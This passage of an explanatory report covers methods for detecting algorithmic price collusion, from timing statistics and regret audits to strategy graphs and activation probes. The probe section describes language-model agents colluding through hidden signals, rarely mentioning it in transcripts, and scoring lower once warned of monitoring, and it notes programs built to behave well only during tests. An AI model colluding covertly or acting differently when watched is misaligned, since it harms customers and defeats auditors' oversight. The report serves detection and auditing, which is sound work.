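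An auditor who finds a common signal should therefore ask why the agents respond to it. The day of the week does not change what petrol costs the sellers, so costs can explain a shared Thursday increase only if something else that happens on Thursdays affects them. A cost increase is a legitimate reason to raise prices, but only by a certain amount. In the example used for Harrington's test, a 30-cent rise in every seller's costs would raise the competitive price by 20 cents, and even a monopolist would add only 15. If all the sellers added a dollar, the cost increase would explain when they raised prices but not by how much.

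## Sampling intervals, fast agents and false alarms

If prices are recorded too infrequently, one seller's response to another's price increase can look simultaneous with it, and an auditor may suspect a common signal. Suppose seller B's software responds to seller A's increases in 90 seconds, and the auditor records both prices once an hour. The two increases appear in different snapshots only if the auditor takes one during those 90 seconds. The chance is 90 / 3,600, or 2.5 percent. Out of 200 responses, about 195 would look simultaneous and 5 would look as if B had taken an hour.

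| Time between snapshots | Responses that appear in a later snapshot than A's increase |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2.5% |
| 15 minutes | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 30% |
| 1 minute | 100% |

A Granger regression on the hourly prices would miss nearly all of B's responses, because it predicts each price only from earlier hours. Granger warned in 1969 that with slow sampling "a simple causal mechanism can appear to be a feedback mechanism", meaning that two series seem to affect each other within the same period. Barnett and Seth (2016) quote this warning in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* and calculate that the measured influence shrinks exponentially once the sampling interval exceeds the true delay.

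However, finer data can hide a link if the test uses too few lags. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, simulated one series that influenced another after about 50 time steps. Granger tests with fewer than 50 lags could not reliably find the link. A test with five lags worked best when they kept between one in 10 and one in 50 of the observations, because the delay then fell within five recorded steps. Similarly, a test with six lags could detect a petrol chain's three-hour response in half-hourly prices but not in five-minute ones. An auditor who doesn't know the delay can try several intervals, but each extra test raises the chance of a false positive.

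Slow sampling can also hide a common cause that the auditor thinks is in the data, as *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) describes. Suppose A raises its price at 10:10 and cuts it back at 10:50. B copies the increase at 10:12, and C copies it at 11:20. Hourly snapshots show B's increase at 11:00, C's at 12:00 and no change by A, so C appears to be following B.

Stock prices show how many lead-lag relations can disappear in coarse data. Curme, Tumminello and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of statistically validated financial intraday lead-lag relationships*, compared each of 100 large American stocks' returns in one interval with every stock's returns in the next. These are the positive links they found in data from 2002 and 2003:

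| Interval | Significant positive links |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 2,252 |
| 15 minutes | 681 |
| 30 minutes | 134 |
| 65 minutes | 29 |
| 130 minutes | 2 |

Shorter intervals also give more observations, which makes weak links easier to detect. To separate the two effects, Curme and colleagues split their 15-minute data for 2011 and 2012 into segments that each had as many observations as the 130-minute series. They still found 124 different links across the segments, compared with one in the 130-minute data.

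### Averages, uneven records and wrong clocks

Some datasets contain average prices instead of snapshots, and averaging can make a follower look like a leader. Suppose B copies A's price an hour later, and the auditor has only two-hour averages. A charged 4.00 in the hour before the two shown here.

| | A, first hour | A, second hour | A's average | B's average | A's likely next price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
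| A's price rises | 3.90 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 3.95 | about 4.10 |
| A's price falls | 4.10 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 4.05 | about 3.90 |

A's average is the same in both cases, but B's average shows which way A's price was moving, so B's past helps to predict A's next price. A Granger test would therefore show a link from B to A even though A ignores B. According to *The Granularity Paradox* (2026), Tiao and Wei showed in 1976 that averaging can make a one-way influence look two-way.

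*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated a one-way influence and then either averaged the observations or skipped some of them. Two variants of the Granger test performed better than the standard one and produced no false links. One subtracts the influence measured in one direction from the influence measured in the other. The other also checks whether the result reverses when the series run backwards. But if two sellers influence each other equally, the subtraction cancels out their influence, so an auditor could miss it.

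Uneven recording can make one agent appear to lead another when neither does. If an auditor's software checks shop A every minute and shop B every ten minutes, and both shops raise their prices at the same moment, A's increase will appear in the record about four and a half minutes earlier than B's on average. Huth and Abergel (2011), in *High Frequency Lead/lag Relationships*, simulated two prices that moved together and recorded them at random times, one more often than the other. When they filled the gaps with the last recorded price, the more frequently recorded price appeared to lead.

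They avoided this with the Hayashi–Yoshida estimator, which leaves the gaps unfilled. It multiplies each recorded change in A's price by every change in B's price whose time interval overlaps with it:

correlation = Σ (A's change × B's change, where the intervals overlap) / √( Σ A's changes² × Σ B's changes² )

If A's increase happened between 10:03 and 10:04 and B's between 10:00 and 10:10, the intervals overlap, so the estimator treats the increases as possibly simultaneous. To measure the correlation at a particular lag, the auditor shifts all of B's times by that amount and repeats the calculation. The method assumes that the recording times do not depend on the prices, which is false for a log that records only price changes.

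Huth and Abergel also tested whether trading frequency alone could explain the leads they found in real markets. They simulated prices with no leader and sampled them at the real assets' trading times. The simulated prices showed no lead, while in the real data a future on the French stock index led shares in the oil company Total by about 0.6 seconds. The more frequently traded asset led in 87 percent of the 820 pairs they examined. They suggest that such assets absorb new information faster, so a genuine lead can still come from both assets responding to the same information.

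Clock errors can reverse the order of events. If B responds to A after 90 seconds but B's clock is two minutes slow, the logs show B acting 30 seconds before A. Auditors need more accurate clocks when agents respond faster. Markets Media reported that Kara Stein, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, objected to the clock standard in a plan for a combined record of American stock trading. She said that with timestamps up to 50 milliseconds out of sync, regulators could work out the sequence of only 8 percent of unrelated equity trades. The CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization Assessment* (2017) explains that the exchanges and other bodies responsible for the record nevertheless decided to keep the 50-millisecond standard. An error of 50 milliseconds would hardly matter for shops whose software responds in minutes.

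### Sellers that update at different times

Many simulations of algorithmic collusion, including Lee's and Lee and Park's, have all the sellers set prices simultaneously in rounds, which real sellers seldom do. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) simulated two Q-learning sellers that updated their prices at random times. When one seller updated, the other did so at the same moment with probability q. The effect of q depended on what the sellers could observe.

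| What each program observes about its rival | Always update together (q = 1) | Update independently (q = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Collusive prices, if programs rarely experiment | Roughly competitive prices |
| Average price since its own last update | Collusive prices, with punishment of price cuts | Profits barely above those of random pricing |
| Current price | Collusive prices, with punishment of price cuts | Still collusive, with punishment of price cuts |

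The programs that observed nothing needed simultaneous updates to reach high prices. When both charged a low price, each program's estimate of what that price earned gradually fell. If they updated together, both estimates fell below the estimate for the high price at about the same time, so both programs switched to the high price and found it profitable. If they updated separately, the first to switch earned little because its rival was still charging the low price. When Conjeaud and colleagues changed one run from simultaneous to independent updates after 100,000 rounds, the programs stopped returning to high prices.

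Simultaneous updates can therefore help to cause high prices, as they did for Hansen and colleagues' experimenting programs. An auditor should measure how often they occur, but hourly data would greatly exaggerate their frequency. If sellers A and B each change their prices once an hour on average, at independent random times, B also changes its price in 63 percent of the hours in which A does. With one-minute data, B does so in only 1.7 percent of the minutes in which A does. A lack of simultaneous updates does not clear the sellers either, because programs that could see a rival's current price colluded without updating simultaneously.

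Tests that assume rounds are also hard to apply when agents update independently. If A changes its price at 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20 and B next updates at 10:25, there is no single "previous round" to put in a regression. The auditor can instead create one row for each of B's updates, containing B's new price, A's price at that moment and A's average price since B's last update. Each row then reflects the information B could have used, but lags are measured in updates instead of time.

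Conjeaud and colleagues argue that their results count against Perth's Fuelwatch scheme, because it combines public prices with simultaneous changes. They contrast it with Germany's fuel price register, which published prices without requiring simultaneous updates and, according to a study they cite, increased competition. Germany's noon rule has since made price increases simultaneous there. The simulations are only suggestive evidence about petrol markets, because they model two sellers that use one learning method and cannot choose when to update their prices. Real sellers can choose, and Conjeaud and colleagues quote a repricing company's advice to make aggressive price moves outside competitors' business hours.

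They also suggest that adding random noise to programs' update times could make collusion harder. A regulator that added such noise would weaken its own timing evidence, because variable delays spread the responses over many lags. In the earlier example with two wiki agents, each five-minute bar of the cross-correlogram had an expected height of about 27 and a standard deviation of about 5. If 60 responses arrive after the same delay, they raise one bar by more than ten standard deviations. If they are spread evenly over an hour, they raise each of 12 bars by 5, or about one standard deviation, which looks like noise.

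The auditor can recover some of the signal by adding the 12 bars together. Their expected total is about 320 with a standard deviation of 18, so 60 extra responses still raise the total by more than three standard deviations. But agents' activity rises and falls from hour to hour, so a window that wide is more likely to pick up shared rhythms.

### One hundred agents and 4,950 pairs

Even with perfect timestamps, most of the pairs a test flags may be innocent. Suppose 20 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 agents are coordinating. A test with 80 percent power flags 16 of them. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, it also flags about 247 of the 4,930 innocent pairs. Only about 6 percent of the 263 flags are correct.

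The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 4,950, or about 0.00001, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with k × 0.05 / 4,950, and flags every pair up to the last one that falls below its threshold.

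Both corrections reduce statistical power. The table gives the average results for a test with a normally distributed statistic, assuming that the 4,950 tests are independent.

| Method | Original data | Twice the data | Four times the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 16 right, 247 wrong | 20 right, 247 wrong | 20 right, 247 wrong |
| Bonferroni | 1 right, 0.05 wrong | 6 or 7 right, 0.05 wrong | 18 right, 0.05 wrong |
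| Benjamini–Hochberg | fewer than 2 right, 0.1 wrong | 11 right, 0.6 wrong | 19 right, 1 wrong |

With the original data, either correction removes almost all the false flags but also misses at least 18 of the 20 coordinating pairs. Without a correction, collecting more data does not reduce the number of false flags. Permutation tests also need many more shuffles to reach such a low threshold, and Curme and colleagues ran a million.

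An auditor can often do better by testing fewer pairs. Suppose only 60 pairs sell the same goods in the same town, and these include all 20 coordinating pairs. Run on just those 60, the uncorrected test flags 16 coordinating pairs and 2 innocent ones, so 89 percent of its flags are correct. The auditor has to choose the 60 pairs before looking at the timing data, or the choice becomes another source of false positives. Retesting flagged pairs on new data also helps. If the auditor retests the 263 pairs flagged originally on a second month of data, about 13 coordinating pairs and 12 innocent ones will be flagged again.

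These corrections protect only against chance. If innocent agents share a common signal, they will exceed even a strict threshold once there are enough data. When Curme and colleagues tested for correlations within the same interval in data from 2011 and 2012, well over 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs of stocks passed even the Bonferroni correction, as expected given that stocks respond to many of the same events.

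Challet, Chicheportiche and colleagues (2016), in *Statistically validated lead-lag networks and inventory prediction in the foreign exchange market*, faced the same limit with individual currency traders. They classified each of up to 500 active traders as buying, selling or neutral in each hour. Testing nine combinations of states for every pair of 500 traders takes about 1.1 million tests, and the researchers set the false discovery rate at 5 percent. They then grouped linked traders and looked for groups that regularly acted before others, which takes far fewer tests than comparing every pair. They attribute simultaneous trading to shared strategies or sources of information, and the delays between groups mainly to strategies that react at different speeds. Even if about 95 percent of the links between traders are real, they are not necessarily evidence of coordination.

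### What data to ask for

An auditor should start by asking for the exact time of every action, not hourly snapshots or daily averages. Even an event log may give the same timestamp to actions that happened separately. *seq2cause* (2026), which presents a method for finding causes in event sequences, lists logging resolution and batching among the common reasons events appear simultaneous. If a server saves its log entries once a minute and stamps them all with the time of saving, the seconds in the timestamps don't show when each action happened.

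The auditor also needs to know how accurate each clock is and which event each timestamp records. A program may decide on a price at 10:02 and send it at 10:03, and the price may appear on the marketplace at 10:06. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) on trading data says that trading venues and their members should be able to identify the exact point at which their systems apply a timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. The accuracy it requires depends on the type of trading. Some venues must have clocks that can record steps of 0.1 microseconds, according to a question published by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026). A clock that records such fine steps can still be a minute wrong.

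Records of what each agent observed, and when, can show that one agent was not reacting to another. In the poster example, shop A raised its price at 10:02 and shop B at 10:09. If B's program last read A's price at 9:59 and had no other way to learn of the increase, it could not have been reacting to it. For language-model agents, the equivalent records are the pages, messages and search results that each agent received. The German wiki's edit log did not include these.

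The auditor should also ask for each program's update schedule, including runs that changed nothing. If B's program runs every ten minutes and its next run after A's increase was at 10:09, the seven-minute delay comes from the schedule, not a decision to wait. The runs without a change show how often B kept its price when A had not moved, and the auditor needs that comparison to judge whether A's increase affected B's price.

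## Tests that disturb the agents or examine how they decide

If shop A never cuts its price, no log can show how shop B would have responded. An auditor can find out by making A cut its price or by examining the program that sets B's prices.

A forced price cut rules out a common signal only if its timing is random. Suppose shop A agrees to let a coin toss decide, on each of 200 mornings, whether it sells at 10 percent off for an hour, and the coin selects 100 mornings for the discount. B cuts its own price within that hour on 30 of the 100 mornings with a discount and on 12 of the 100 without one. If A's discount had no effect on B, a gap that large would arise less than 1 percent of the time. The wholesaler's price list and B's own schedule can't explain the gap, because neither depends on the coin. Comparing B's average price on the two kinds of morning, hour by hour, shows how strongly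 B responds and for how long.

This shows that A's price affects B's, but a competitor may also cut its price when a rival does. To tell competition from coordination, the auditor has to look at what happens afterwards.

### A forced price cut in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two sellers that each used a Q-learning program to set prices. Such a program keeps a table that estimates the current and future profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate for the current situation but sometimes tries another at random. In this study, a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations, so each table had 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing at random and experimented less and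 less over time.

The researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, and ran each combination 1,000 times. The average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 for the one they studied most closely.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had simply learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price and then let both follow the strategies they had learned. The rival cut its price in response. Prices stayed low for a while and then gradually returned to their earlier level.

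The study's demand equation shows why a short punishment is enough. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Suppose both sellers charge 1.77, which gives a Δ of 0.86. Seller A would earn the most in a single period by cutting its price to 1.60. The path of prices below is invented, but the profits are calculated from the equation.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | Change from before the cut |
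| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.321 | |
| Forced cut | 1.60 | 1.77 | 0.351 | +0.030 |
| 1 later | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.272 | −0.049 |
| 2 later | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.289 | −0.032 |
| 3 later | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | −0.017 |
| 4 later | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.321 | 0 |

A gains 0.030 from the cut and then loses about three times as much, so it does better by leaving its price alone.

B's price cut is weak evidence of collusion, because a competitive seller facing a price of 1.60 would go even lower, to about 1.53. The return to 1.77 is much harder to explain as competition. A seller that considered only the current period would never go back up, since it earns 0.351 by charging 1.60 against a rival at 1.77 and only 0.321 by also charging 1.77. If B had ignored its rival's cut, the high prices would look more like a mistake, as they were for Hansen and colleagues' experimenting programs.

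Calvano and colleagues also reduced the weight the programs gave to future profit until punishment could no longer deter them. Δ fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. Most of the remaining 0.16 may be an artefact, because the available prices did not include the exact competitive price, and rounding to the next price up gives a Δ of about 0.12.

The study's main weakness is how long the programs took to learn. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 16 years for a shop that changes its price every ten minutes, although prices began to rise much earlier. Den Boer and colleagues also re-examined the simulations and concluded that they are not sufficient evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude (cited in Hartline, Long and Zhang, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024).

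### High prices without watching the rival

If punishing rivals keeps prices high, a regulator might ban programs from using rivals' past prices. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, tested such a ban in a version of the same market with five possible prices, letting each program see only its own last price. Over 100 runs, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

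Courthoud then forced one program to make its most profitable one-period price cut. The rival could not see the cut and did not change its price. The first program then lowered its price further and earned less for a few periods before returning to the high price. Courthoud calls this self-punishment.

This happens because the programs rarely experiment late in training. If a program experiments in 1 percent of periods, it does so twice in a row in only 1 of 10,000 pairs of consecutive periods. So after it tries a price cut, it almost always returns to its existing strategy in the next period, which sets the very low price. The program's table then records the cut as a small gain followed by a larger loss. To learn that a moderate cut would be profitable if it lasted, the program would have to try it in successive periods.

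An auditor who forced one program to cut its price and watched only the rival would see no reaction and could wrongly conclude that prices were competitive. Whether the programs' behavior is collusion depends on the definition, though customers pay the high price either way. Courthoud points out that it meets Harrington's definition, which requires only that firms' strategies reward high prices and punish departures from them. It is not tacit collusion in the usual sense, because neither program can respond to the other.

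### Retraining one seller against the other

Courthoud proposes a test that doesn't depend on which program does the punishing. The auditor freezes one program's strategy and makes the other relearn from scratch. If the second program finds a more profitable strategy, its old one wasn't the most profitable response to its rival. In Courthoud's simulations, retraining raised profits when the programs had been colluding, whether or not they could see each other's prices. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining didn't find a more profitable strategy.

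The results of Calvano and colleagues suggest that the test would miss well-learned collusion. In the combination they studied most closely, half of the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium, where neither program could gain by changing its strategy alone. Across all the runs, the programs earned on average only 0.2 percent less than they would have with their best possible strategy. Retraining could therefore barely have raised their profits, even though they were collecting 85 percent of the gains from perfect collusion. Courthoud's coarser set of prices and stronger competition between the products may have left more room for improvement.

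The test could also flag innocent sellers, because any rival that prices badly can be exploited. In Lee's overpriced gpt-5-nano markets, for example, a retrained seller would probably have profited by undercutting the others, though the sellers showed no sign of a joint plan.

Courthoud considers live retraining impractical. While the firm's program relearned, the firm would have to set bad prices for a long time and every rival's program would have to stop learning. Courthoud's alternative uses only one firm's records, which show the profit and the situation that followed whenever its program experimented with an unusual price. Courthoud took the most recent observation for each combination of situation and price, worked out the best strategy these observations implied, and compared it with the strategy the program actually used.

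The new strategy chose lower prices when the programs had been colluding, and brought no improvement when the rival had always priced competitively. But when Courthoud tried it out for programs that could see each other's prices, the new strategy did not earn significantly more, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the data too closely. Old observations cause a related problem, because a program that has almost stopped experimenting may have last tried a particular price when its rival was following a different strategy.

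### Measuring the profit a seller passes up

The audit designed by Hartline and colleagues tests whether a seller could have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another, given its rivals' prices and the customers at the time. The extra amount it could have earned is called its regret. The earlier calculation of what a Perth petrol station could have gained by undercutting BP by a cent was an informal version of this test.

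Let pₜ be the price the seller charged in round t, c its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold at price p. A replacement rule σ swaps each price for another wherever it occurs. The calibrated regret over T rounds is the largest value, across all such rules, of

(1/T) Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

One of the paper's examples shows why the audit examines each price separately. Each buyer values two sellers' goods at random amounts between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price. This earns it 0.178 per buyer. No single price would have earned it more than 0.177, so a simpler test that compared its earnings with those from the best single price would find nothing wrong. But seller 1 would have earned 0.197 if it had charged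 0.52 instead of 0.66 each time, so its calibrated regret is about 0.019.

The audit does not have to establish intent or communication because it defines non-collusion by what a seller does. A seller passes, regardless of what its rivals do, if it always charges roughly its most profitable price given the conditions it faces. A colluding seller repeatedly gives up immediate profit because it expects to earn more later, and this shows up as regret however the arrangement began. Sellers can also respond to a common signal without regret, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher then.

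This definition classifies some behaviour unexpectedly. The two shops that used the calendar to take turns holding sales were coordinating, but they would pass. Each did the best it could given what the other was doing, so neither would have any regret. The slow seller in the earlier example of fast and slow software never colluded in the ordinary sense, but it has a small but persistent regret. It charged 3.57 because it expected the fast seller to react, and it would have earned slightly more by charging 3.35 if the fast seller's price were fixed. Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence and regard such outcomes as collusive.

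### What the regret audit needs from the seller's logs

For each round, the auditor needs the probability that the program would charge each possible price, the price it charged, and the quantity it sold. The auditor doesn't need rivals' records. To estimate sales at prices the seller didn't charge, the auditor relies on the program's random experiments. Suppose the program charges 0.52 with 5 percent probability and sells 0.4 units whenever it does. The auditor counts 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 units in those rounds and zero in the others, which averages to the correct 0.4.

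The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost either, only a plausible range. The audit uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret, which favors the seller. It then adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the permitted regret, r.

The margin is large because rarely tried prices give noisy estimates. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

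T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the permitted error rate and π is the lowest probability with which the program charges any price. With ten prices of up to 1, a permitted regret of 0.05, an error rate of 5 percent and a lowest probability of 1 percent, T is about 6.8 billion rounds, which would take 215 years at one round a second. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so less data might be enough in practice.

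The first version of the audit required programs to charge every possible price some of the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement, since a seller may have ordinary reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For a price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the sales that would be worst for the seller's case. If the seller sells 0.4 units at 2.99, the auditor assumes it would also have sold 0.4 at 3.00. The seller passes only if its regret is low even under these assumptions.

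A seller that never changes its price produces no Granger links, but it would usually fail the refined audit, because its records can't show that a different price would have earned less.

The refined audit can still pass sellers whose prices are too high. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but would have been only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would therefore fail if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and note that vendors could be required to log the costs entered into their software.

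That comparison leaves out the margin for error. Each seller experimented in 1 percent of a million rounds, spread over 19 prices. At 95 percent confidence, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 150, although the sellers earned less than 0.2 per round. Every seller in the simulation, competitive or not, would therefore have failed the formal test.

### Mapping a program's replies

The regret audit uses only situations that actually arose. An auditor that can query the pricing programs can also learn what they would do in situations that did not arise. Eschenbaum and Meylahn freeze both sellers' programs, query each for its next price after every possible pair of last prices, and draw the results as a strategy graph. Each point in the graph is a pair of prices, and an arrow leads from it to the pair that would come next.

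Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price, which makes nine points. If they compete, all nine arrows may lead straight to "both low", including the arrow that starts there. If they collude with a brief punishment, "both high" leads back to itself, "both low" leads to "both high", and the other seven points lead to "both low". The punishment is then a bottleneck, because every path back to the high price passes through it.

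Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure the bottleneck by counting the points whose path to the final outcome runs through the busiest intermediate point, including that point. The count is 8 in the collusive example and 1 in the competitive one. A second measure counts the arrows that enter the final outcome, which number 2 in the collusive example and 9 in the competitive one. Neither measure requires knowing which prices are high, what the goods cost or how much customers buy.

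To see whether the measures track collusion, they compared them with Δ in four sets of strategies:

| Strategies | Number | Correlation of bottleneck with Δ | Correlation of direct entries with Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Nash equilibria with three prices | 101 | 0.94 | −0.83 |
| Q-learning with 15 prices | 1,800 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| A different learning method, five prices | 600 | 0.66 | −0.41 |
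| Q-learning pairs, half of them rematched | 1,000 | 0.69 | −0.60 |

The researchers formed the rematched pairs from programs trained in separate runs. These pairs had an average Δ of 0.14, compared with 0.65 for programs that had learned together, so the collusion depended on each program's experience with its particular rival.

A correlation of 0.67 means that the bottleneck accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in Δ. That is useful for choosing which sellers to investigate, but no one has established a cutoff above which a graph indicates collusion. A bottleneck can also come from the programs' arbitrary responses to situations that rarely occurred in training.

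The measures miss collusion that relies on permanent punishment. If any price cut makes both sellers charge the low price forever, no arrow leads back to the high price, and most of the graph looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria that the measures treated as competitive, 27 used this kind of punishment. The Q-learning programs rarely learned such strategies.

The number of possible situations is another obstacle. If three sellers each choose from 100 prices, there are a million possible combinations of last prices, and a trillion if their programs remember two periods. Language models are even harder to map, because their replies can depend on the wording of everything they have read.

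### Reading models' internal activations

When the agents are language models, researchers can look for collusion in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes its input. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Probes may detect coordination that agents never mention, which Lee and Park's comparison of sellers' reasoning with their prices could not do.

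In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues trained probes on four models with publicly available weights, using 50 committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on different tasks such as sabotaging code reviews and slanting news stories. In another test, agents playing blackjack used hidden signals in public messages to count cards together.

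Because an auditor doesn't know which agents are colluding, they have to combine the probes' scores for individual agents into a single score for the group. Ten agents form 1,013 possible groups of two or more. The auditor can, for example, score the most suspicious group or average over all the groups. No method is known to be best for every group size and signal strength, and none performed best in every test.

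The researchers report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the blackjack games, the best probing method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell collusive games from honest ones without examples. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs. The probes' scores somewhat overstate what an auditor could expect, because an auditor would have to choose a method before knowing which one worked best.

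The probes carried over only partially to agents that nobody had told to collude. Rose and colleagues tested them in other researchers' environments where collusion had emerged on its own. In one of these, the agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor reading the transcripts would have had little to find. The probes may have learned to recognise when an agent is following an instruction to collude, which these agents had not been given.

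Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up by Das and colleagues, who told colluding agents that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked collusive runs above honest ones about as well, but a fixed threshold could catch far fewer collusive runs. Suppose honest runs score up to 0.3 and collusive runs score at least 0.7, so the auditor flags anything above 0.5. If the warning lowers the collusive scores to about 0.4, the ranking is still perfect but the auditor flags nothing.

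### How much access each test requires

The test in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol, 2020) needs the least access because it uses only public prices and a record of outside shocks to demand. The regulator looks for the demand functions under which the observed prices are closest to competitive ones, then checks whether the remaining gaps look like the small errors of imperfect competitors. The regulator must assume the general form of both demand and the errors.

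| Test | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit to competitive prices | Public prices and demand shocks | Collusive prices may fit a different demand function |
| Random price cut | Control of one seller's price, and rivals' public prices | Competitors respond to price cuts too |
| Regret audit | One seller's price probabilities, prices and sales, and a range of costs | Needs very large logs, and a wide cost range hides high prices |
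| Retraining on records | One seller's prices and profits, and the inputs to its program | Misses well-learned collusion |
| Strategy graph | Answers from every seller's program | Misses permanent punishment |
| Activation probes | Every agent's activations, and labelled examples | May miss collusion unlike the examples |

More access does not always make a test more conclusive. A random price cut requires no access to the rival's program, yet it is the only test in the table that rules out a common signal by design. Probes require the most access, but they only detect a resemblance to past examples.

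### Live experiments and recognisable tests

Experiments in a real market affect people who never agreed to take part. In the simulated market above, A's forced cut from 1.77 to 1.60 lowers B's profit by 29 percent in that period. Customers benefit from a price cut, but a forced increase would cost them money and could do lasting harm. BP's skipped Wednesdays in Perth were experiments of this kind, and the petrol chains ended up raising their prices together without a leader. An auditor who repeatedly made one seller raise its price could teach the others to follow.

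An auditor can limit the harm by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking after every trial normally raises the risk of a false alarm, but Rose and colleagues describe sequential tests that avoid this. In the coin-toss example, suppose the auditor knows that B cuts its price on 12 percent of ordinary mornings and wants to test for a rate of 30 percent after a discount. The auditor starts a running total at 1 and, after each discount, multiplies it by 0.30 / 0.12 = 2.5 if B responds or by 0.70 / 0.88, about 0.8, if B doesn't. If the auditor stops when the total reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. If the true rate is 30 percent, this would take roughly 30 discounts on average instead of 100.

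Running copies of the programs in a simulated market avoids the harm. The auditor can start the same program from the same history hundreds of times and, in half of the runs, force a price cut. But a frozen copy can't show how the program would keep learning, and the auditor must make sure that the firm uses that program.

Hartline and colleagues raise two further objections to tests with simulated inputs. A program can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone can try, so collusion may occur only in conditions the auditor never tests. A firm could also design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

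A random price cut in the live market is harder to recognise as a test if it is no larger than the seller's usual price changes. The regret audit uses records of ordinary trading, so there is no test for a program to recognise. A firm can still deceive the audit by entering a falsely high cost into its software. The program would then charge prices that are too high for the firm's true cost, but its regret would be low when calculated from the false cost.

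## How competition authorities and courts use timing evidence

Most of the tests in the last section need a seller's logs, program or cooperation. A competition authority usually starts with none of these and must justify a raid or a demand for documents before it can get them. Statistics help most at this early stage. To prove a cartel, the authority generally also needs evidence of how the sellers reached an understanding.

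### What authorities have said they use

A screen is a statistical check that flags a market for investigation without proving a breach. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) reviews the known examples. Many authorities keep their screens secret so that cartels can't adapt to them, and those that announce a screen rarely disclose its method or success rate. Harrington and Imhof cite a 2016 workshop at which 15 of 27 authorities reported doing some screening.

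Most published screens measure how spread out the bids for public contracts are, rather than when firms acted. One common measure is the coefficient of variation, which Li used to measure how regularly Moltbook agents posted. In Harrington and Imhof's example of a frozen perch cartel, the coefficient for prices was 0.022 while the cartel operated and 0.095 afterwards. Costs were only slightly steadier during the cartel, so they can't explain the difference. This screen picks up the same steady prices that vary too little for a Granger test to detect anything.

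The Swiss authority, COMCO, combined the coefficient of variation with a measure called relative distance, which is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. When firms have agreed who will win, the others tend to bid safely above the winner and close to one another. Two invented tenders show the effect:

| Bids, thousand francs | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
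| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 108, 109, 110 | 0.04 | 8.0 |
| 100, 103, 109, 118 | 0.07 | 0.4 |

The first tender looks more suspicious on both measures. When COMCO applied them to road-building contracts in the See-Gaster region, the results were inconclusive, possibly because only some firms and tenders were involved. COMCO then picked out the suspicious tenders, looked for firms that often bid together in them, and checked whether those firms took turns winning. It opened an investigation in 2013 and in 2016 fined eight firms a total of about 5 million francs. According to the OECD, this was the first case to begin with a statistical analysis of this kind.

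The methods in this report appear much less often in published enforcement:

| Method | Documented use by an authority |
| --- | --- |
| Spread of prices or bids | Cases in Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico |
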